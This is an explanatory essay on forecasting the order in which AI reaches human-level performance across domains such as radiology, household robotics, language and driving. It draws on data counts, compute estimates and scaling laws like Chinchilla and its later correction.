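# Predicting which domains AI will master first from data, compute and expert effort

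## What is being predicted, and from what?

Artificial intelligence has advanced unevenly. Computer programs wrote fluent essays years before any robot could reliably clear a table, although most people would call the essay the harder job. Some forecasters try to predict the order in which machines will match people at different kinds of work. They base their predictions on how much recorded experience a machine can learn from for each kind of task, how much computation the learning takes, and how much skilled human labour goes into it. They don't try to predict when one system might match people at everything.

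By the end of the 2010s, AI was much further along with text than with handling objects. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an online review of five fields, reports that in December 2019 Google's PEGASUS program produced human-level summaries of several kinds of document, though with occasional false statements. The review also reports that robots were far behind people at handling objects. Robots have since narrowed that gap but not closed it. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a 2026 pilot in San Francisco in which Tau Robotics hires out humanoid robots to vacuum and wipe counters. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the robots and mostly tell them where to vacuum.

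Robot makers blame a shortage of data for robots' slow progress. Xinrui Bi of the manufacturer AgiBot does so in The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, and the American company Figure writes in *Introducing Index* that the data for a general-purpose robot "doesn't exist on the internet". Figure was launching its own data-collection app, so it had a commercial interest in that claim. Essay-writing programs, by contrast, had an enormous amount of text to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the results were known. A forecast based on it would have to define what counts as one kind of task and what counts as matching people at it.

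### Domains and human level

A domain is a family of tasks that share skills and data, such as translation, driving or theorem proving. A job usually spans several domains, so a forecast about one domain is not a forecast about employment. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Supervising examinations, conferring with other doctors and teaching took up much of the rest. Hospitals could therefore keep hiring radiologists even if machines matched people at reading scans. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025.

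Human-level performance means matching a stated group of people on a stated task, at a stated reliability and, for most practical purposes, a stated cost. Superhuman performance means outperforming the best human practitioners on the same task. Changing any of these criteria can move the predicted date by years, as it does for reading chest X-rays.

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a program to detect pneumonia and compared it with four radiologists on 420 images. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that show the disease with the share of diseased images that are flagged. The program scored 0.435. The radiologists averaged 0.387, and three of them scored below the program, but the best scored 0.442. The program therefore reached human level in 2017 if the reference group is the average radiologist, but not if it is the best of the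 four, although the paper's abstract claims a level "exceeding practicing radiologists".

Even the comparison with the average is shaky. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) reanalysed the result using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The program scored 0.77 and the radiologists scored 0.73, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 0.83 that includes the program's score. Rajpurkar and his co-authors also had no independent answer key, and scored each reader by agreement with the other readers, including the program.

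The choice of reference group matters more in some domains than in others. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that programs that sort photographs in the ImageNet collection went from average human accuracy in 2015 to superhuman accuracy in 2017. In limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, programs reached average human skill in 1997 and superhuman skill in 2015. These dates are rough. "Superhuman" on ImageNet meant half the human error rate, with no test against the best human sorters, and around 6% of the collection's labels are wrong, which makes very low error rates hard to interpret. Still, poker comes first by 18 years if the two domains are ranked by when programs reached average human skill, but by only two years if they are ranked by when programs became superhuman.

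The choice of task matters as much. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tests general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult scans of many kinds, and in September 2025 no model matched even trainee radiologists on it. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%, against 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. A second version of the test, released in 2026, had 200 cases and allowed the answer "I don't know". On that version, Gemini 3 Pro nearly equalled the human experts on raw accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Much of the 32-point gap between Gemini and the board-certified radiologists had disappeared with the change of cases and rules. Results also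 depend on the hospital. Mousa notes that a diagnostic program's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data.

The radiologists, however, did better than the best model on reliability. The newer test's main score adds points for confident correct answers and deducts them for confident wrong ones. The Decoder reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best model 758.

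Reliability may be the whole difficulty for household robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that making a robot do a task once is much easier than making it do the task hundreds of times a day for years. In September 2026, Figure announced that its Helix 2.5 system had completed 56% of its trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that these are company figures without independent review. If the robot completed each chore 56% of the time and failures were independent, it would complete all three on about 18% of visits.

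Cost is the setting people most easily forget. CheXNet costs almost nothing to use because it runs on a single consumer graphics chip and classifies a scan in under a second. Tau's robots cost $50,000 each to build and clean for $30 an hour, but a technician watches over the robot as it works, so little can be inferred from that price about what it can do alone. Anyone predicting when robots will do housework at a human level has to decide whether to count the technician's hours.

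### How a model learns, and where the inputs enter

The systems in these examples, apart from the poker programs, are mostly neural networks: mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. The number that measures the error is the loss. For one X-ray, CheXNet's loss is

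$$L = -w_{+}\,y\log p \;-\; w_{-}\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the image carries a pneumonia label and 0 if it does not, and $p$ is the probability of pneumonia that the network gives. Suppose the label is positive. An output of $p = 0.9$ then costs about 0.1 before weighting, and an output of $p = 0.1$ costs about 2.3, some 22 times as much. The factors $w_{+}$ and $w_{-}$ make the rarer label count for more, since a network could otherwise do well by never finding pneumonia at all. Every such correction takes arithmetic. Researchers count the total in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call it compute.

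Developers of large models usually train them in stages, starting with pretraining, which is the broadest. A language model learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, across a very large body of writing. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers. Pretraining takes in most of the data and has traditionally used most of the compute. Expert effort goes into the engineering and the selection of text. A good deal more went into writing the text, by people who produced manuals, proofs and court judgments for their own purposes.

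Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful. People write example answers for it to imitate, or rate its attempts. This takes far fewer examples than pretraining, but each one costs much more, particularly where only a specialist can judge it.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well, often forms a large part of this stage. Because the model learns from its own attempts, the developer needs fewer recorded examples but more compute, as well as a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Experts may spend their time building these checks instead of demonstrating the work. Tau's chief executive describes the same sequence for housework, saying his robots will first learn to imitate people and then to exceed them.

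Rajpurkar and colleagues built CheXNet by taking a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and training it further on 98,637 chest X-rays. Software labelled these X-rays by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. Doctors had written those reports years earlier while treating patients, and the four radiologists in the study labelled only the 420 test images. Counting only the expert work done for the study would therefore miss nearly all the expert effort behind CheXNet.

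The inputs can also substitute for one another. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure reports that a controller trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion, with reinforcement learning in simulation, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Its later test of Helix 2.5 comes close to isolating the effect of pretraining. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure trained two networks of the same design on identical data for the household tasks. One started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on Index, the company's collection of recordings of people at work. Graders who did not know which network was which passed 9% of the first network's trials and 56% of the second's. A trial passed only if the robot finished the whole task without a human intervening for safety. Pretraining uses compute as well as data, however, so the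 test measures their combined effect.

Algorithms are a fourth input, and the hardest to measure. They include the design of a neural network and the procedure that trains it or, outside neural networks, whatever method a program uses to find good actions. Unlike data, which is measured in tokens or hours, and compute, which is measured in FLOP, algorithms have no natural unit. Researchers can only measure them indirectly, by how much less data or compute a new method needs for the same result. Poker programs improved as their algorithms changed. In 1997, Loki estimated how good its hand was and assumed that opponents always bet as well as possible. In 2007, Polaris used counterfactual regret minimisation, which goes repeatedly through the possible lines of play and adds up how much better each alternative action would have done. Cepheus used a leaner variant in 2015 and became unbeatable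 at limit poker. Computers also became much faster over those 18 years, so this history doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. Algorithms also depend on expert effort, since researchers' work produces most of them.

### Extrapolating scores and reasoning from requirements

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) distinguishes two ways to forecast what AI will be able to do. Trend extrapolation predicts future performance from past performance and its rate of change. He calls the alternative first-principles reasoning, which means working out what a task requires and what is available to meet those requirements: training data, computation, an easily obtained signal of success, and the example of the human brain, which shows that certain resources suffice. Forecasts of this second kind are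 input-based. They may still project a trend, but in inputs such as compute rather than in performance scores.

Erdil argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks where AI already has some minimal competence, and that reasoning from a task's requirements does much better where AI has little or none. For example, the best model on the original RadLE radiology test scored 30% in September 2025 and 51% in November. A straight line through those points reaches the radiologists' 83% around February 2026. Two points make a poor trend, but the prediction was not absurd, since the best models came close on raw accuracy in the second version of the test. If a robot fails at every towel, however, its scores stay flat at zero and give no information about when they will rise. Erdil adds that benchmark scores don't rise linearly with time, so even with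 a few early scores, extrapolation can predict success decades too late.

Erdil's case against extrapolating from current AI is stronger than his case for the alternative, reasoning from inputs. He gives telling examples of economists and technologists who assumed future AI would resemble the AI of their day and missed what came next, but these don't show that reasoning from inputs would have done better. The best-known forecast he cites in favour of that method, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI, is for 2029, so it can't be judged yet. Erdil also concedes that the method leaves a large unknown. He thinks that on most tasks developers can already match the brain's computation and a person's lifetime of data, but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

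Domains can also cross Erdil's dividing line. In March 2025, he named robotics as a field with no good benchmarks and very poor performance. Figure scored its 56% eighteen months later, on its own test. If others repeat that test for a few years, there will be a bed-making trend to extrapolate.

Erdil expects AI to reach human level first in domains where it has "more of a data advantage and less of an algorithmic disadvantage" compared with people. A broader, testable hypothesis is that AI reaches human level earlier in domains with more data, compute and expert effort relative to what each domain requires.

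The phrase "relative to what they require" could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. If AI masters driving late despite millions of hours of recorded driving, a defender can always reply that driving must have needed more. A fair test has to estimate the requirement before anyone knows the result, and define "human-level" the same way across the domains it compares. It also has to allow for new algorithms, which can lower the requirement in one domain without lowering it in a related one.

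The hypothesis has some support within radiology. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the AI models available, while spine, thyroid and vascular imaging have few, partly because developers need scans common enough to supply many annotated examples. Ultrasound is harder because operators take the images from many angles, without the standard views of an X-ray, so a program has more variation to learn. But the number of products is a poor measure of skill, and companies may have started with the diseases that hospitals would pay most to detect.

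## How much usable data does each domain have?

Language assistants are the best case for studying how data helps AI master a domain, because OpenAI published detailed counts of the data used to train two of their predecessors. GPT-3 (2020) learned to continue almost any kind of text. InstructGPT (2022) was an early assistant, made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions.

### From web text to an assistant

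GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, and its largest source of text alone came to 570 gigabytes. To build that source, Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded pages that bore little resemblance to a set of good reference texts. They also removed near-copies, which left about 410 billion tokens. They then added 89 billion tokens from another set of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

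OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on only 300 billion tokens, giving extra weight to the sources its researchers thought were better. Common Crawl made up 82% of the collected text but 60% of the training text. Training used the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI therefore had web text left over and chose to repeat better text instead of using more of it.

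The compute follows from the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to shift the weight. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training text, applies the same approximation to newer models. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has only 4 billion weights but took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3, because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

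Brown and his co-authors also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million weights, on the same 300 billion tokens. With the data held constant, any difference between the versions came from their size and the compute that went with it. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, scores rose smoothly with size. The largest version reached 71.2% when its prompt included some worked examples, ahead of the 68.0% scored by a system that had trained on the test's own questions and could look up documents. On Natural Questions, which tests finer details of Wikipedia, it scored 29.9%, against 36.6% for a specially trained system that also answered without looking up documents. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of data, since no two versions were the same size but trained on different amounts of text.

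GPT-3 still made a poor assistant. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories instead. That was a reasonable continuation, since writing exercises on the web often appear in lists.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-generated answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

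A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give each answer a score $r$. The scores are set so that the chance of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, it wins about 88% of the time. In the final stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant towards high-scoring answers, using 31,000 prompts for which nobody had to write or rank answers.

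Training on the demonstrations took about 0.1% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took 1.6%. Yet the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

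The judges belonged to the same group that had supplied the training data, which might have biased the results, but contractors who had supplied none gave similar verdicts. The preference for the small model shows that it gave people more of what they had asked for, not that it knew as much as the large one. Most of its knowledge presumably came from pretraining. Over 96% of the contractors' dataset was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although Ouyang and colleagues checked this only on a few hand-picked prompts. They never tried the demonstrations on a network without pretraining, so we don't know from this work what 13,000 examples would have achieved alone. I think a small amount of purpose-made data had a large effect on a model that had already been trained on a very large amount of general data.

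Drexler foresaw some of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that translation programs already learned from general text, including tens of millions of paired sentences at Google, and that broader reading could teach them the history or chemistry a good translator needs. He also proposed that machines learn to predict human approval from news, fiction, law and advice columns, and from volunteers who tried to fool them. InstructGPT's reward model similarly predicts which answers people prefer, though it learned from rankings by paid labelers. In these passages Drexler identified the kinds of data that language assistants learn from, but he didn't predict a general-purpose assistant.

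### Existing, obtainable and relevant data

GPT-3's developers could download most of the data they needed. In other domains, a lot of data exists that no developer can get, and some of what developers can get doesn't show how people do the work. A useful count must therefore distinguish between existing data (everything anyone has recorded), obtainable data (what a developer can lawfully and practically acquire) and relevant data (what records the skill the machine is meant to learn).

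Educating Silicon's blog essay *On the ordering of miracles* estimates that music has more obtainable data than medicine, even though medicine has more data overall, because access to patients' scans is much harder to arrange. Spotify carries about a hundred million songs, while the world's hospitals produce hundreds of millions of medical images every year. Access could also limit the data available for surgery. Surgeons perform about 2 million operations a year with the da Vinci robot, and these could be used to teach a machine to operate if the manufacturer records them and has the rights to use the recordings.

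Even data on a company's own servers may be off limits. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used customers' prompts from a trial page, where it repeatedly notified users that their text might be used for training, but not prompts from customers' finished products. It also used at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal information.

Relevance is harder to judge than access. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a financial model in a spreadsheet. A thousand finished spreadsheets show what the result looks like, but not the order in which an analyst built one, what she checked, or which assumptions she tried and dropped. Scientific papers also mostly leave out the failed experiments and the reasons for trying the one that worked. Forethought adds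 that current models learned how the Transformer, the network design they run on, works from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, and would have learned far less from the original paper.

Within software, Forethought considers coding data abundant but data that demonstrates good judgment about what research to pursue much scarcer. If that is right, forecasters who rely on inputs such as data should expect AI to write a specified program long before it can choose a worthwhile experiment, even though both tasks are part of the same job. Developers can try to fill the gap by recording people's screens as they work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

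Physical skills raise a different difficulty because a recording may not capture the whole skill. A driving log can include the steering along with the camera's view, so it records the skill itself. A video of someone folding a towel shows the hands moving but not how hard the fingers press. As Figure has complained, the web therefore has plenty of footage for household robots but very little data for controlling a robot's motors.

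The table gives the scale of the data in several domains. Dashes mark the domains that lack a comparable figure.

| Domain | Amount | What the number counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | 36 trillion tokens | Tokens used to train Qwen3, the most in a list of open models | *ÜberWeb*, February 2026 |
| Code | Billions of lines | Human-written code from which AI learns | Forethought, September 2026 |
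| Video | — | — | — |
| Driving | 250 million miles | Driving data from Tesla cars equipped with the company's self-driving software | Educating Silicon, about 2023 |
| Robot manipulation | Over 1,000 hours | Human motion used to train Figure's Helix 02 controller | Figure, by September 2026 |
| Medical images | Hundreds of millions a year | Images produced worldwide, most of them hard to obtain | Educating Silicon, about 2023 |
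| Recorded office work | — | — | — |

These figures are rough and measure different things. The driving and medical figures are about three years old and reliable only to an order of magnitude. The text figure counts what one developer trained on, which can include repeated passages and machine-written text, so it doesn't estimate how much people have written. Other open models used less, with 28 trillion tokens for Liquid AI's LFM-2.5 and 17 trillion for Arcee AI's Trinity Large. The robot data total is for a single controller, and the company Figure has been collecting more recordings since.

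### Measured in human lifetimes

Tokens, miles and hours are easier to compare when each is divided by the amount one person takes in. For language, the 2023 book *Multimodal Deep Learning* cites a 1995 estimate by Hart and Risley that an average young American child hears around 6 million words a year. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 8 million tokens a year, or 160 million by the age of twenty if the rate stays the same. GPT-3 trained on about 1,900 times as much, and Qwen3 on 225,000 times as much. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute would add about 5.5 million words a year to the human total, which would roughly halve both ratios.

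For handling objects, though, robots have less data than people. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has lived through about 117,000 waking hours by the age of twenty. The 1,000 hours of human motion used to train Helix 02 equal about two months of that, or less than 1%. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the robot's controller was also trained in simulation and people spend many of their waking hours sitting still.

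Driving falls in between. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles, so Tesla's 250 million miles represent about 400 driving lifetimes. That is more than any person would need to learn to drive, but it was not enough for AI in 2023, when Educating Silicon still described driving as out of reach, partly because driving tolerates far fewer mistakes than essay writing.

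Ranked by lifetimes of data, text comes first, then driving, then handling objects, as the hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three domains and their results were already known. The ratios can also be read in two ways. They show how much more material a language model has than a person, but also how much more it uses to reach a comparable level, since people can usually pick up a new language task from a brief instruction or a few examples, as Brown and colleagues remark. A robot that learned as efficiently as a child would need far less data to learn to fold towels.

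### Why raw volume misleads

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text for GPT-3 and kept about 1.3% of it by size. A forecast of GPT-3's abilities based on the raw total would have overstated the usable data by a factor of nearly 80. Part of the discarded text was duplicates. A press release that appears on a thousand websites counts a thousand times in the raw total, but a model learns little from it after the first few copies. Much of the rest was noise, such as menus, spam and garbled pages.

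Copies also distort test results. If a test question appears in the training text, the model may answer it from memory. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a programming error left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They later estimated that the effect was small on most tests, and they dropped or flagged the results they trusted least.

The third problem is variety, which a count of miles or tokens doesn't measure. Motorway traffic is more uniform than city traffic, so another million motorway miles may add little to a car's ability to cope with cyclists and parked vans. When the task itself is narrow, uniformity can help by reducing the amount of data needed. Educating Silicon suggests that if prostate operations are nearly all alike, a few hundred thousand recordings might be plenty to learn the procedure.

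A small dataset can be more useful than a much larger one if its examples are more varied and relevant. In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They trained other copies on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, nearly 80 times as many. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the demonstration-trained model only about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%.

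What customers wanted explains the result. Public compilations favour tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as classification and answering questions with known answers. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test did favour the demonstrations, because its prompts came from the same source as theirs, and a test made of classification tasks might have reversed the result. This dependence on the task matters to a forecaster because the million examples were relevant data for one domain and mostly irrelevant for a neighbouring one, yet any table of data stocks would list both domains as "text".

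### When public text runs short

In 2020 OpenAI had more text than it needed, but that surplus is disappearing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, reports that the datasets used to train general-purpose models have recently grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expects public text and other kinds of data to support at least a few more years of growth, but thinks human-written text might run out by 2030.

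The date depends surprisingly little on how much text there is. If the largest training run uses $D$ tokens, the usable stock is $S$, and the runs keep growing at this rate, then a single run will consume the whole stock after

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln 2.7}\ \text{years}$$

If training datasets keep growing at their recent rate, a stock of text ten times what today's largest training run uses would last 2.3 years, and a stock a hundred times as large as that run's data would last 4.6. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025, even 3,600 trillion would be used up by about 2030. An estimate of the world's text that is wrong by a factor of ten therefore changes the date when text runs out by little more than two years. Training on all the text 3.4 times, as GPT-3 did with Wikipedia, would add only 15 months. A slower growth rate would matter more, and Epoch AI thinks the rate could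 well change.

Developers already train on images, audio and video as well as text, and they have models generate worked reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI expects this generated reasoning to let training compute keep growing while human-written data grows much more slowly. It also expects demand for specialist data on valuable problems to rise. Forethought judges that the shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. It also cautions that models often learn less from machine-generated text alone than from a mixture that retains some human writing.

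Forecasters disagree about how much the data shortage matters. Educating Silicon expected data to become the main constraint in many domains, while Epoch AI argues that compute limits progress more. Much of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI's argument concerns general-purpose language models, which start with an immense stock of data and can use compute to generate new practice material. Epoch AI accepts that particular applications may have data bottlenecks. Household robots have no comparable stock, and even if no new text were added, there would still be far more data for language than for folding towels.

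Forethought raises a more basic objection to forecasting from data stocks. If AI systems become good enough at AI research to invent an algorithm that learns from data as efficiently as people do, AI would need only about as many examples of a job as a human trainee does. Forethought thinks companies could gather those in a few months. Ranking domains by how much data they have would then lose most of its predictive value. But AI research would have to be automated first, and Forethought concedes that a lack of data could plausibly delay that, because so little of what researchers do when they choose and interpret experiments has been recorded.

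## How much data and compute does a required accuracy take?

Whether a domain has enough data depends on how much the task requires. Forecasters estimate that requirement in advance mainly with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. The best-known scaling law describes language models, but forecasters have also applied it to domains very different from text, such as driving.

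### The scaling law for text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

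As before, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which still can't be certain which word a writer will choose next, so no amount of data or compute removes this term. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of weights, and the third the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test its findings.

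A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 13.5% ($e^{-2}$) to the token that came next. At the floor of 1.69, that probability is about 18.5%. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.690 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002, so the shortage of text added about four times as much to the loss as the shortage of weights. Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times its size and had used the same compute.

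The part of the loss above $E$ is the reducible loss. To halve the data term, a developer has to multiply the data by a factor $k$ such that $k^{\beta} = 2$, so

$$k = 2^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.28$, halving the data term takes $k = 11.9$ times the tokens. By the same reasoning, halving the size term takes 7.7 times the weights. Compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute.

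These numbers depend heavily on the exponents, and the published exponents were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a chart in the original paper. Their fit gives $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the discrepancy arose mainly because their fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the discrepancy. The original formula also implied that a model trained with Chinchilla's compute should see about 70 tokens per weight, although the team had used 20. The new fit resolves this inconsistency, since it implies about 20.

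With the corrected exponents, halving the reducible loss takes 6.7 times the data and 49 times the compute. The gap between the original and corrected fits widens as the target gets harder. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 3,700 times the data with the original exponent and 540 times with the corrected one. If training datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year, reaching those sizes would take 8.3 years with the original exponent and 6.3 years with the corrected one.

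The floor is also uncertain. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.25 by the original fit and 0.16 by the corrected one, so the same experiments give quite different estimates of how much better a text model can get. In 2023 Epoch AI built a forecast on the original law and allowed for error by giving each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. The corrected $\beta$ is 1.7 of those standard deviations from Epoch AI's central value, so even this fairly generous allowance only just covered the mistake.

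### Available data against tolerable error

Educating Silicon's 2023 essay *On the ordering of miracles* uses the Chinchilla law to explain why computers learned to paint before they learned to drive. The essay plots each domain by the amount of training data a developer could obtain and the error rate users would tolerate. Curves based on the law show how much more data a lower error rate requires. AI should arrive first in domains where data is plentiful and users tolerate more errors.

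Image generators can learn from the vast and varied stock of pictures on the web, and they can tolerate errors because a user who dislikes one result can ask for another. Self-driving cars can tolerate very few errors, and their makers had to build their training sets from scratch. Protein design tolerates even more failure than image generation, because a laboratory that needs one working protein can test ten candidates. Robot surgery combines scarce data with almost no tolerance for error. A domain's tolerance for error depends partly on how easily someone can catch and discard a failure, which can differ greatly between two tasks that are equally hard to learn.

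The essay compares the error rates that are tolerable in art and driving. An image generator is good enough with an error rate of 50%. Human drivers have a collision every 20,000 to 500,000 miles, depending on the kind of driving. If each tenth of a mile counts as one output, that is one failure in 200,000 to 5 million outputs. A self-driving car that matches human drivers must have an error rate 100,000 to 2.5 million times lower than the image generator's.

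In a footnote, the author estimates that cutting error by five orders of magnitude would take about 15 orders of magnitude more data and 30 more of compute under the Chinchilla law. Dividing the five orders by the law's exponent gives the increase in data, which is 5/0.28, or about 18 orders, with the original exponent and 5/0.366, or about 14, with the corrected one. Compute would increase by between 28 and 33 orders. If Tesla's 250 million miles of recorded driving had achieved only the reliability of an image generator, 14 orders of magnitude more data would mean driving about four billion light-years.

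The author doesn't believe this figure either, and gives two reasons why the law doesn't apply. It was fitted to language models that predict the next token, and other domains have laws with different constants. It also describes loss, which needn't fall in proportion to task failures such as crashes. The author still thinks that "some similar scaling law almost certainly does" apply to driving, but predicts that hard problems will be solved sooner than such a law suggests, because new methods can lower error without more training data. One such method lets a model use more computation on the parts of an answer that need more thought.

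Another weakness, which the essay doesn't discuss, is that the arithmetic depends on an arbitrary choice to count each tenth of a mile of driving as one output. If each full mile counts as one output, the required improvement shrinks tenfold and the extra data shrinks by a factor of between 500 and 4,000, although the driving is the same. The chart is useful for ranking domains roughly, but not for estimating how much data they need.

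### Fitted laws in other domains

Researchers have since fitted laws to several of the domains on the essay's chart. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) studies models that generate video of traffic. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that the lowest loss for a given amount of compute $C$, in units of a trillion operations, follows

$$L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955\,C^{-0.154}$$

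If a developer divides compute optimally between weights and tokens, the Chinchilla law implies that reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the original values, this exponent is also 0.154, and with the corrected ones it is 0.178. The close match is probably a coincidence, but these exponents don't suggest that video improves much more slowly with compute than text does. The paper warns that its estimate of the loss floor is uncertain because the dataset was finite.

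Some published exponents help developers divide a compute budget between model size and data, but don't show how quickly results improve. *Chimera* (2026), for example, reports that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of about 0.5 for images and 0.56 for low-resolution video.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from camera images. The error at the end of the path fell towards a floor with an exponent of about 0.40, so halving the error above that floor took less than six times the data, a smaller increase than text requires. Yet the researchers calculated that improving on their best result by 1% would take 4,000 more hours of recordings, 3% would take 29,000 more and 5% would take 273,000 more.

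The floor explains the apparent contradiction. Their fit implied that only about 7% of the remaining error was reducible, so a 5% improvement would remove most of that 7%. But the floor was specific to that network, and a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192. The forecasts were also too optimistic. The researchers' formula, based on runs of up to 2,048 hours, predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve an accuracy that took 8,192.

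For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used far more data, about 447,000 hours from human drivers at Waymo. They trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move, and found that loss again fell as a power law in compute towards a floor. At a given compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on more examples. Their compute budgets spanned little more than two orders of magnitude, and they caution that establishing a true power law for path errors would take many more.

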